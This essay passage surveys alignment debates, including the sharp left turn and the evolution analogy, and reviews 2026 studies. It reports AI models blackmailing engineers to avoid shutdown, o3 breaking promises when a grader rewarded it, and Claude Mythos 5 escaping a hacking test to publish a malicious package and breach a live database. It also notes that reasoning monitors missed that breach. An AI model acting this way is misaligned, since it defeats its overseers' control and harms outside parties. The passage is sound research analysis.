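|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why someone must align a powerful system | 1–9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
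| From safe training to dangerous use | 10–15 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Giving a system the intended goals | 16–24 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seeing and checking what an AI does | 25–33 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Other schemes | 34–36 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The state of the field | 37–43 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The team largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training on an exact loss function doesn't produce a matching inner goal, and that corrigibility does not come naturally to a system that plans towards outcomes. They rejected the pivotal act. They accepted that something has to end the period of danger, but not that it had to be one sudden move by a few people. Some preferred to use AI to support regulation, explain the risks or improve alignment. They also disagreed that a surviving world needs the sort of plan Yudkowsky has in mind.

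Item 38, his complaint that the field avoids the lethal problems, was among the controversial ones. Two people said they couldn't evaluate it because it depends on who counts as part of the field. Item 21, the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment does, also divided the team.

Eight people from one company are a small sample, and their ratings combined agreement with each statement and agreement about the risk. The organiser later wished the team had rated the two separately. Respondents often accepted a statement but not what Yudkowsky inferred from it. According to item 26, for example, catching a medium-strength AI plotting murder doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger AI that won't plot murder. One respondent mostly agreed, but added that such a discovery would massively change the debate about AI risk.

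The team listed work on cooperation between developers, monitoring what models can do, limiting how far systems plan towards outcomes of their own, and interpretability, rather than settling on a single hard problem. In a later review, the organiser said they were working on basically all of it.

### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. One sympathetic reader divided the case into three claims. The first is that no existing alignment plan works even on paper. The second is that even careful people would fail to make a good plan work on the first critical try, much as a new rocket engine almost always blows up in its first full test. The third is that people will not be careful, because they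 are racing. On this reading, any one of the claims is enough for disaster, so anyone defending a plan has to answer all three.

A critic of the book tried to answer the first two with a plan to build a stable society of roughly human-level AIs and commit to building nothing more powerful. The critic called this plan deeply irresponsible, with a worryingly high chance of extinction, and conceded that it did nothing about racing, but saw no reason to put its chance of failure above 90% if people carried it out. If that is right, even this plan might meet Yudkowsky's low bar, which shows how strong his claim is.

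Item 4 of Yudkowsky's 2022 list says that people can't just decide not to build AGI, but MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt. lc cites the book as evidence that item 4 was probably wrong. He points out that many hundreds of thousands of people must cooperate closely to make and run frontier models, and that governments could interrupt this cooperation. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had always made an exception for a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software. Either way, Yudkowsky, who wrote the longest list of technical obstacles, now puts much of his hope in a halt that would avoid them.

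Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The essay treats the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. The book cites disturbing chatbot behaviour, including antisemitic outbursts, as evidence that training produces alien drives. Mechanize replies that such behaviour is rare and that antisemitism is a familiar human prejudice.

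The charge that the case is unfalsifiable resembles lc's main complaint about the original list. lc argues that the list relies so heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" that almost nothing a present-day model does could count against it. Christiano, by contrast, predicted in 2022 that early transformative AIs would train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. lc judges that events in the four years since have favored Christiano. A commenter thought his record wasn't hugely different from that of the list's author, and reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the slow takeoff he once thought more likely.

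Yudkowsky's usual defence, according to lc, is that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This is a fair point about forecasting, but if the theory makes no distinctive predictions about what happens before the outcome, doubters can judge it only by its argument until the outcome is known.

Some alignment researchers find the argument suggestive but not conclusive. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AIs end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He works on the problem because he thinks that outcome is plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. He can treat the items on such a list as risks to reduce without believing that any of them is certain to be fatal.

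### Whether the hard part has moved

Matthew Barnett started a different dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He recalled that MIRI used to stress two problems, specifying what people value as an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad, and getting an AI to pursue whatever that function rates highly. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the first with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about.

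Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this first problem look much easier, because it generally did what he meant, not just what he wrote, and could tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an average person. He thought developers might soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He concluded only that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

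Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had misread him. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. Human wishes are complicated, which he considers a problem because developers must get all of that detail into what the AI prefers. Getting it into what the AI can predict is much easier, and an AI can predict people's wishes perfectly without sharing them.

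Another participant argued that if a program can include an instruction to ask a language model what is good, its description of human values is very short, so values may no longer be such a small target. A defender of MIRI replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this solves part of alignment. Others found the comparison weak because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system making the decision.

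Barnett also answered the objection that ordinary human judgement is too low a standard. Yudkowsky's own bar was that somebody should survive, and Barnett argued that this shouldn't require a perfect account of human values. But a rough account may not be enough even for that, because a very capable system that searches for whatever gets the most approving answers from a model will tend to find the cases where the model's answers are wrong. The same problem applies to asking a model which actions are corrigible.

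Barnett quotes an admission from MIRI's side that it hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before matching people in general science. In the discussion, one person replied that language models were a small piece of good news, since future systems might do some of their thinking in readable sentences, but that the rise of deep learning was a huge setback because trained networks are so opaque.

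Both sides are partly right about the history. In the 2017 talk, Soares described the critical work as learning what people value and connecting the result correctly to what the AI does. By 2022, he thought most of the difficulty lay in aiming an AI at anything at all. So the emphasis changed, but the problem that MIRI now calls hard was there from the start, and GPT-4's good judgement did not solve it.

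The way value specification became easier is awkward for anyone choosing a research problem. Companies trained larger models on more text, mostly for reasons unrelated to alignment, and the models gained a working knowledge of human values as a result. A researcher who chose value specification as the failure point in 2017 would have been right that it was unsolved and that plans depended on it, but largely wrong that solving it required specialists.

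## The sharp left turn: abilities that generalise further than alignment

Soares worries about the sharp left turn itself, and he never expected AIs to stay ignorant of human values. In a 2022 footnote, he wrote that systems would improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and that this would give people a false sense of security.

He expects some team to build an AI that can master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world largely on its own. It probably wouldn't need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that its good behaviour will fail at the moment it gains these abilities.

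### The mechanism, step by step

Soares explains the turn with an invented company called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. They want the systems to accept shutdown, so they teach them to let certain characters remove them from a game. They also want the systems to avoid large side effects, so they teach them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and the staff decide that alignment was easy after all.

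In nearly all of these different games, a system does better if it forms accurate beliefs, plans ahead and doesn't convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, so training on them strengthens the same general skills. Soares compares these skills to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for anything else people count. He says good abilities form something like an attractor well, meaning that systems with very different training tend to end up with them.

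These skills stay reliable in unfamiliar territory because contact with the world exposes errors. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, which raise the loss in training, so gradient descent removes the error. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". False beliefs still cause failures after training. A bridge based on false physics falls down even if nobody trained its designer on bridges.

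Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. Suppose OpenMind wants a system that does what its operators ask (goal A), but the system has learned to seek whatever a game counts as a score (goal B). Like the X-ray program that detected chest drains, this system can score as well in training as the intended one if both goals lead to the same actions there, so gradient descent doesn't favour A over B. Outside training the two goals may lead to different actions, but pursuing B doesn't make the system's predictions false. The system gets what it was after, so experience doesn't correct its goal.

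In the last step, the system's new abilities undermine its old restraints. While OpenMind's system was weak, it habitually left a game when a certain character arrived, and it couldn't work out how the habit interfered with its goal. Once it can reason about its own situation, it can see, like the robot sent to fetch coffee, that it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. Soares expects the shutdown training to stop working then, and the system to deceive the staff if that is useful. The training against wishful thinking survives, because wishful thinking would hurt the system whatever its goal.

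Soares thinks ordinary training produces general skill without producing general honesty, and that the difference stays hidden until the general skill appears. He doesn't mean that honesty works in fewer places than skill does, since a system that cared about honesty in general would be honest in both physics and politics. The sharp left turn also doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that people can't rewrite their own brains, yet they still outstrip every other animal.

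### Whether human evolution is evidence

Soares's central analogy, which Yudkowsky's list also uses, is human evolution, the only known case in which general intelligence developed. Soares says that people still eat because food tastes good, even though they, unlike apes, can work out how a meal would affect their reproduction. Clever people, he says, are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their pleasures with calculations about reproduction. He also thinks human abilities grew abruptly, since people now far exceed other animals in flying speed, altitude and the cargo they can carry.

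Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this jump happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but on Pope's account all of that learning dies with it, and only genes reach the next generation. He puts rough numbers on the waste. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes

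$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates for every single step of natural selection. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Brains had been improving smoothly, according to Pope, and the jump came from getting past this one bottleneck.

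AI developers don't face this bottleneck, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, with an objective that doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to judging car safety by a company whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps.

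He also disputes what evolution shows about goals. Each person learns afresh from the rewards around them, and modern people did not learn on the savannah and then move to cities. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs than one system before and after a distribution shift.

Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate sharply, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they seek out useful training data for themselves. He expects smaller jumps than human culture produced, and thinks researchers can first study both processes in current systems.

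Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Partly because of the prize, Jan Kulveit wrote *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), which called part of the essay's account of evolutionary history misleading. Other critics objected to Pope's standard of evidence, arguing that few comparisons of any kind would survive if people had to discard every historical case whose cause they understood. One reader later asked whether reasoning models had changed Pope's mind, since these models do much more of their reasoning between parameter updates.

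In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell finds the same history encouraging. He argues that evolution aligned humans rather well, since people haven't gone extinct, most of them still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

Pope's argument seems strong against using evolution to forecast how suddenly AI will improve, but weaker against the claim about goals. That claim requires only that two goals agree throughout training and differ elsewhere, which can happen in a neural network whether or not anything similar happened in human evolution.

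### The case that alignment generalises further

Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge go further and argue that alignment will generalise *better* than abilities. Steven Byrnes summarises their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that has adopted people's preferences can therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and ask or act cautiously when it is unsure.

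Pope adds that alignment methods developed for one model have tended to work on the next. He lists eight such methods, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in AI, such as more efficient ways to spread training over many chips. He expects none of the advances to conflict seriously with any of the methods. One critic agreed about these advances, but thought they were all rather small and that the concern should be large ones.

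A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that developers can provide more detail than evolution did. Evolution gave people a few crude drives that only roughly track reproduction. Language models learn from millions of anecdotes about how people felt, from court judgments and from thousands of philosophy books.

All this helps if the AI is trying to act on what it knows about people's preferences. Soares doubts that training will make it try, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. It also matters which part of the prediction they are discussing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind split it into claims that could be true or false separately:

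1. An AI's abilities will generalise to many new fields. Stronger versions add that this will happen in all fields at once, or in a sudden jump.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People won't be able to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't fix the problem in time.

They also described how steady progress could lead to a jump. A system might improve gradually at many skills while the lack of one other skill, such as understanding its own place in the world, holds them all back. When it acquires that skill, the others suddenly become much more useful.

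Pope's case against the evolution analogy counts mostly against the sudden-jump version of the first claim, and his 88 pairings count mostly against the second claim. But the danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because a slow turn that nobody could correct would be just as deadly. According to a later comment on the breakdown, a broader account of AI risk needs only the first and third claims and a weaker version of the second, in which alignment techniques fail on more powerful systems for some reason. For instance, interpretability tools might miss a system's deceptive reasoning.

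### Who does the learning

Byrnes thinks both sides have a point because they are picturing different kinds of AI. He says open-ended progress needs a way to generate new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build further ideas on those. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data.

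AI can do this where another program can check the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero got better at chess for as long as its training ran, because the rules determine who has won. Proof-checking software can provide a similar check in mathematics, where AI has since solved some famous open problems. But there is no such checker for law, military strategy or running a business. People manage in those fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice.

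Byrnes also appeals to discernment in disagreeing with Pope about data. Pope treats new experiments as the limit on how fast an AI could learn. Byrnes observes that some scientists get far more out of each measurement than others, and that the data they need is often already in published papers.

Byrnes judged that no public model had all three ingredients to a significant degree when he wrote. Models could generate ideas and often judge them sensibly, but unless developers retrained them, they kept the results only within a limited working memory. A person who spots a mistake can drop the belief for good.

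The optimists' argument works fairly well as long as people select and accumulate the discoveries. When people and AIs discover something together, the people can say what they think of it. If an AI runs the whole loop without supervision, its discoveries keep giving it new options and concepts, so it repeatedly causes its own distribution shift. Its beliefs stay accurate because it can check them against the world, but it has no similar check on its goals.

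Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, so he makes up a better one. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to leave descendants, so she gives them drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests her design in Africa, where it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have the drives she installed, but they have changed the world beyond anything in her tests.

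The story also answers lc's point about small steps between models, which a commenter also raised under Byrnes's review. Byrnes replied that humans have had essentially the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them more computing power or better training. He expects the equivalent change in AI to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that developers will waste that time.

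Unlike Ev, developers can watch their creations. Byrnes considers live supervision more valuable than testing beforehand, but he doubts that people will stay involved in every step. An AI chief executive, for example, would have to keep figuring out new things that nobody could approve in advance. Another hope is that an AI could use the full loop on a technical problem without also rethinking what it wants. Byrnes calls this step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". He leans pessimistic overall and mentions, as a last resort, building AIs with social and moral drives something like ours and accepting whatever they come to want, as people already do with their children.

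### What would count as evidence

On Byrnes's account, the turn has not happened yet, and nobody can settle the argument by observing today's models. This means that much evidence can't count against the theory. Soares raised the same objection to his own view and answered by saying in advance that he would not count it against his view that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer others. He wrote that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its descendants.

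He admitted that, inconveniently, his model implied most of the advance warning had already arrived. He thought people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the model, or if an AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify those thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. Superintelligence without such a turn would convince him he was wrong, but too late to redirect anyone's research.

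A threshold that he can't describe beforehand makes a weak test, but Byrnes's version allows a better one. Researchers could take an AI that generates, selects and accumulates knowledge with little supervision, in a field without an automatic checker, and measure whether it tells the truth, accepts shutdown and stays within its instructions. They could then let it work until it has ideas and options its developers didn't foresee, and measure again, including in situations where it has good reason to think nobody is checking. If several increasingly able systems passed, the second of Krakovna's claims would look wrong. If the systems kept their abilities but stopped behaving well, Soares would have strong support.

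No published study has done this, but researchers can already ask two easier questions: whether good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar situations, and whether training a model to be more capable makes that behaviour carry over less. Four publications from 2026 are relevant to these questions.

### Teaching good behaviour before it is needed

The first comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its initial training on general text, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that face a temptation and behave well, and another on 230,000 in which the AIs behave badly. The third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

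On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. On most chat tests, the version trained on good examples did about as well as the one trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the version that had seen neither. When the models had to act as agents, for instance on impossible coding problems that encourage cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly. The examples had less effect as the situations became less familiar, much as Soares would expect. But scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved during the reasoning training, which had nothing to do with safety, so at this level more ability doesn't simply mean worse behaviour.

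This is evidence about behaviour before the turn. The reasoning training made the models more capable, but developers supplied the tasks and answers, and no model was building up knowledge by itself.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to fix the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this sort. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%.

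The researchers then achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens of quite different material, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

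This is a success for the optimists, since a principle learned in one setting governed behaviour in another. Training directly on imitations of the test generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, which is how Soares expects a patch to behave.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but they tested this on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result can't show what would happen under training that rewards ability alone. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which is somewhat better evidence. All of this evidence comes from systems before the turn, and the researchers say they don't know how the methods will scale. Two months later, Anthropic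 published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for monitoring AI.

### What training for ability does to a model's aims

Neither study examines whether a model becomes less attached to its developers' intentions as it gets more capable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves just like one that does whatever earns a high score. This is the situation of goals A and B at OpenMind.

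To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards some behaviour *f* while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy got the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies do *f*:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership doesn't}) - R(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

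A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during another group's training. Its average gap on one aspect of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

They then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on abilities and left out safety training. On trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early stage to the late one. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

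In the most telling test, which was about honesty, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
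| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As o3's abilities grew, its honesty came to depend much more on what gets rewarded. This fits well with Soares's claim that nothing pulls a system towards the intended goal. The researchers' explanation is slightly more worrying. They suggest that tracking the grader scores well across many different tasks, so varied training may favour it just as it favours general skills.

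But the late model was also more honest than the early one when its documents said the grader rewards honesty. After a turn of the kind Soares describes, neither set of documents would sway the model whenever honesty got in its way. No one has tested what such a model does when no grader exists, or when it could take over the grading. The result also comes from one run on fairly short tasks, without the safety training that companies normally add. The finding shows a change in motivation before the turn, in roughly the direction the theory predicts.

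### Models that got out of a test

The last piece of evidence comes from four accidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In the most alarming case, Claude Mythos 5 chose to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It used most of its nearly 1,900 actions to find a way to do this. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

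In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. Anthropic tested how much that mattered by rerunning the model from selected points with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real network just before it committed to the plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. Only telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet completely stopped the upload by that route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, and 40% of the time when three of the model's turns came in between.

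That looks like a mild form of Soares's last step, in which pursuing a task weakens a restraint. Other details don't fit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. One of the other models, an internal research system, stopped its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most reruns. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two did so only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated, so it is harder to predict how they would behave on a real network.

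The incidents therefore belong before the turn as well. The systems had familiar faults and had become capable enough for those faults to do damage, but no model's aims diverged from its task as it learned. The incidents do bear on Krakovna's third claim, about whether people would notice in time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. When its staff ran new monitoring programs over the records, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

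## When a necessary unsolved part should come first

A researcher could accept everything Soares predicts about the sharp left turn and still ask why work on it should come first. People who advise starting with the hardest part tend to give two answers at once.

The information argument for starting with problem C is that if C will make the plan fail, it is better to learn that before spending years on A and B. The necessity argument is that the plan can't work while C remains unsolved, so progress on A and B alone achieves nothing. Mayer's post relies mostly on the information argument, complaining that time spent on A is wasted if C fails. In the replies under *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, Mayer switches to the necessity argument and writes that nobody can solve 90% of alignment and survive on that.

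The two arguments lead to opposite advice once work on C starts going badly. Someone who started with C to gain information now has it and should drop the plan, while someone who started with C because it is necessary still needs C solved and should look for more people to work on it.

### Finding out early

A commenter under Mayer's post pointed to an older essay that makes the information argument more carefully, Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018). Steinhardt recalls that he used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while giving an algorithm the statistical properties he wanted, then realise it was too inflexible for any realistic use. After more than a year of little progress, he changed his approach and began finishing a project every four months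 on average, though he partly credits other changes.

The rule behind his approach is easy to derive for two tasks. Suppose a plan needs both. Task 1 costs $c_1$ hours and succeeds with probability $p_1$, and task 2 costs $c_2$ hours and succeeds with probability $p_2$. If the first task fails, the researcher abandons the plan and never pays for the other. The expected cost is therefore

$$c_1 + p_1 c_2 \quad \text{with task 1 first, or} \quad c_2 + p_2 c_1 \quad \text{with task 2 first.}$$

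Task 1 should go first if the left-hand sum is smaller. Moving the terms around turns that condition into

$$\frac{1-p_1}{c_1} > \frac{1-p_2}{c_2}.$$

So the researcher should start with the task that has the larger chance of failure per hour of work. A good order saves time if the plan is going to fail, but the plan succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2$ in either order.

The same rule appears in research on testing systems that work only if all their parts work. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews this research and gives the general result for any number of parts that fail independently. It is optimal to test the parts in order of cost divided by chance of failure, smallest first.

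Which part should come first depends on how long each part takes as well as how likely it is to fail, as an example from Steinhardt shows. An easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the first task fails, the second can be skipped. Doing the easy task first therefore saves 240 minutes one time in ten, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first saves 30 minutes six times in ten, or 18 minutes on average. The easy task should go first, even though it will probably succeed.

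But this assumes that a task fails only at the end. Steinhardt's other method assumes that failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while the work lasts. If a task takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, failures then arrive at the rate

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{t},$$

which is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one. Now the hard task should go first.

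| When a failure shows | Expected total, easy task first | Expected total, hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of the task | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment during the task | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

The methods disagree because they use different expected times for the hard task. If failures can show up midway, a researcher who is going to fail at the hard task usually finds out before the fourth hour, so its expected time drops from 4 hours to about 2.6. Dividing its 60% chance of failure by 2.6 hours gives 0.23 again, so both methods apply the same rule. Only a few minutes are at stake here, and Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice.

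The example implies that the part of an alignment agenda most likely to fail can be a poor place to start, if it takes long enough to find out whether it works. Suppose one part has a 95% chance of failing but nobody will know for 20 years, and another has a 10% chance of failing and takes a year. Dividing the chance of failure by the time needed to find out gives 0.0475 per year for the first part and 0.1 per year for the second, so the information argument favours starting with the second, even though it will probably work.

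Steinhardt's remedy for this is de-risking, in which the researcher looks for a quick way to tell whether a task can be finished. Someone who needs a huge dataset might download a few thousand examples and read some of them by hand. Someone building a system with three components can substitute a fake version of one, perhaps one given the answers, to see how well the whole system could perform. A mathematician can look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. These tests reduce the effort counted in the rule without changing the chance of failure, so they move doubtful parts to the front. Christiano's habit of looking for a concrete story in which a method fails serves the same purpose for an alignment plan.

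Sometimes one part can't begin until another is finished, which limits the orders a researcher can choose from. According to Ünlüyurt, finding the best order under arbitrary constraints of this kind is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. The same is true if the parts don't fail independently. Alignment subproblems probably aren't independent, since a better understanding of how networks represent goals would help with several of them.

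An attempt on a research problem also rarely gives as clear a result as a test of a machine part. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Wu (2026) models a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is and can spend resources to think up new approaches, some valid and some flawed. Even a valid approach takes a long time if the problem is hard, so when an approach hasn't worked yet, the solver can't tell whether it is flawed or needs more time. Wu shows that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and ones the solver had already given up. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, going back would never make sense. An early attempt on C may therefore leave us somewhat less hopeful without showing whether C can be solved. Steinhardt notes that one failed experiment may cover 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so he treats it as informative only if he can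 work out why it failed. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason.

A more serious problem for the alignment version is that the rule assumes there is another plan to turn to. The time it saves is valuable because the researcher can spend it on something else. Mayer accepts this, and writes that people should switch if C turns out to be impossible, or much harder than the problems on some other route. But Soares thinks that probably every workable plan has to solve his hard problem. If he is right, proof that it can't be solved would not free anyone to work on a better alignment plan. It would still be an excellent reason not to build AGI, though MIRI and tsvibt already don't want it built. The information argument therefore works best for a failure point specific to one plan, and the case for starting with a problem like Soares's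 has to rest on necessity.

### What the next year of work buys

Suppose a plan has three independent parts and needs all of them. Its chance of working is

$$P = p_1 p_2 p_3.$$

Suppose the three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. Then P = 0.036, so the plan fails about 96% of the time, nearly always because of the third part. These three chances are invented, as are all the probabilities that follow except one from Ngo.

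The claim that nothing else counts is literally true only if the third chance is zero and will stay zero, in which case work on the third part wouldn't help either. If that chance is above zero, progress on the other parts also raises P. Raising 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies P by 1.125, bringing it to 4.05%. To match that, work on the weak part has to raise its chance from 0.05 to 0.05625, a gain of 0.625 percentage points.

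That is a low bar, which explains why the necessity argument is so appealing. Raising the weak part from 0.05 to 0.15 would triple the plan's chances. But if a year's work would raise it only to 0.055, P would grow by a factor of just 1.1, and the researcher would do better to spend the year on the part already at 0.8.

What matters is the proportional gain per unit of effort. If a year of work raises part *i* by $\Delta p_i$, the researcher should choose the part with the largest

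$$\frac{\Delta p_i}{p_i}.$$

Mayer's point about the weakness of a part concerns the denominator. The numerator concerns a point a commenter made to Mayer, that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable attack on it. People disagree about whether effort on the hardest alignment problems changes the numerator at all. Soares calls a solution to his hard problem "necessary but not sufficient", so even on his view the other factors are below 1 and somebody has to raise them.

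The number of people already working on each part also affects the numerator. The Global Priorities Project, which studied how to divide effort between causes, has a rough model for problems whose difficulty is unknown by orders of magnitude. In this model, every doubling of resources adds about the same chance of success. If 20 people work on the weak part and 500 on another, doubling the effort takes 20 recruits for the weak part and 500 for the other. This supports Soares's complaint, which is largely about how few people work on the core. But the model breaks down outside the range where the difficulty could plausibly lie. If the weak part would certainly take more work than 21 people can do, adding a twenty-first person doesn't raise the chance of success.

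### Doubt about the failure point itself

So far the weak part has been weak for certain. In practice, researchers disagree about whether the sharp left turn will happen. Let *q* be a researcher's credence that the failure point is real, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that if it isn't real the third part simply works. Then

$$P = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times (1 - q + 0.05q).$$

Compare a ten-point gain on the weak part with a ten-point gain on the part at 0.8. Raising 0.05 to 0.15 adds $0.72 \times 0.1q$, or $0.072q$. Raising 0.8 to 0.9 adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0.95q)$, or $0.09 - 0.0855q$. The weak part is the better choice when

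$$0.072q > 0.09 - 0.0855q, \quad \text{so when} \quad q > \frac{0.09}{0.1575} \approx 0.57.$$

| Credence that the failure point is real | Plan's chance before the work | Ten-point gain on the weak part adds | Ten-point gain on the 0.8 part adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 1.4 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.57 | 33.0% | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.9 | 10.4% | 6.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 3.6% | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

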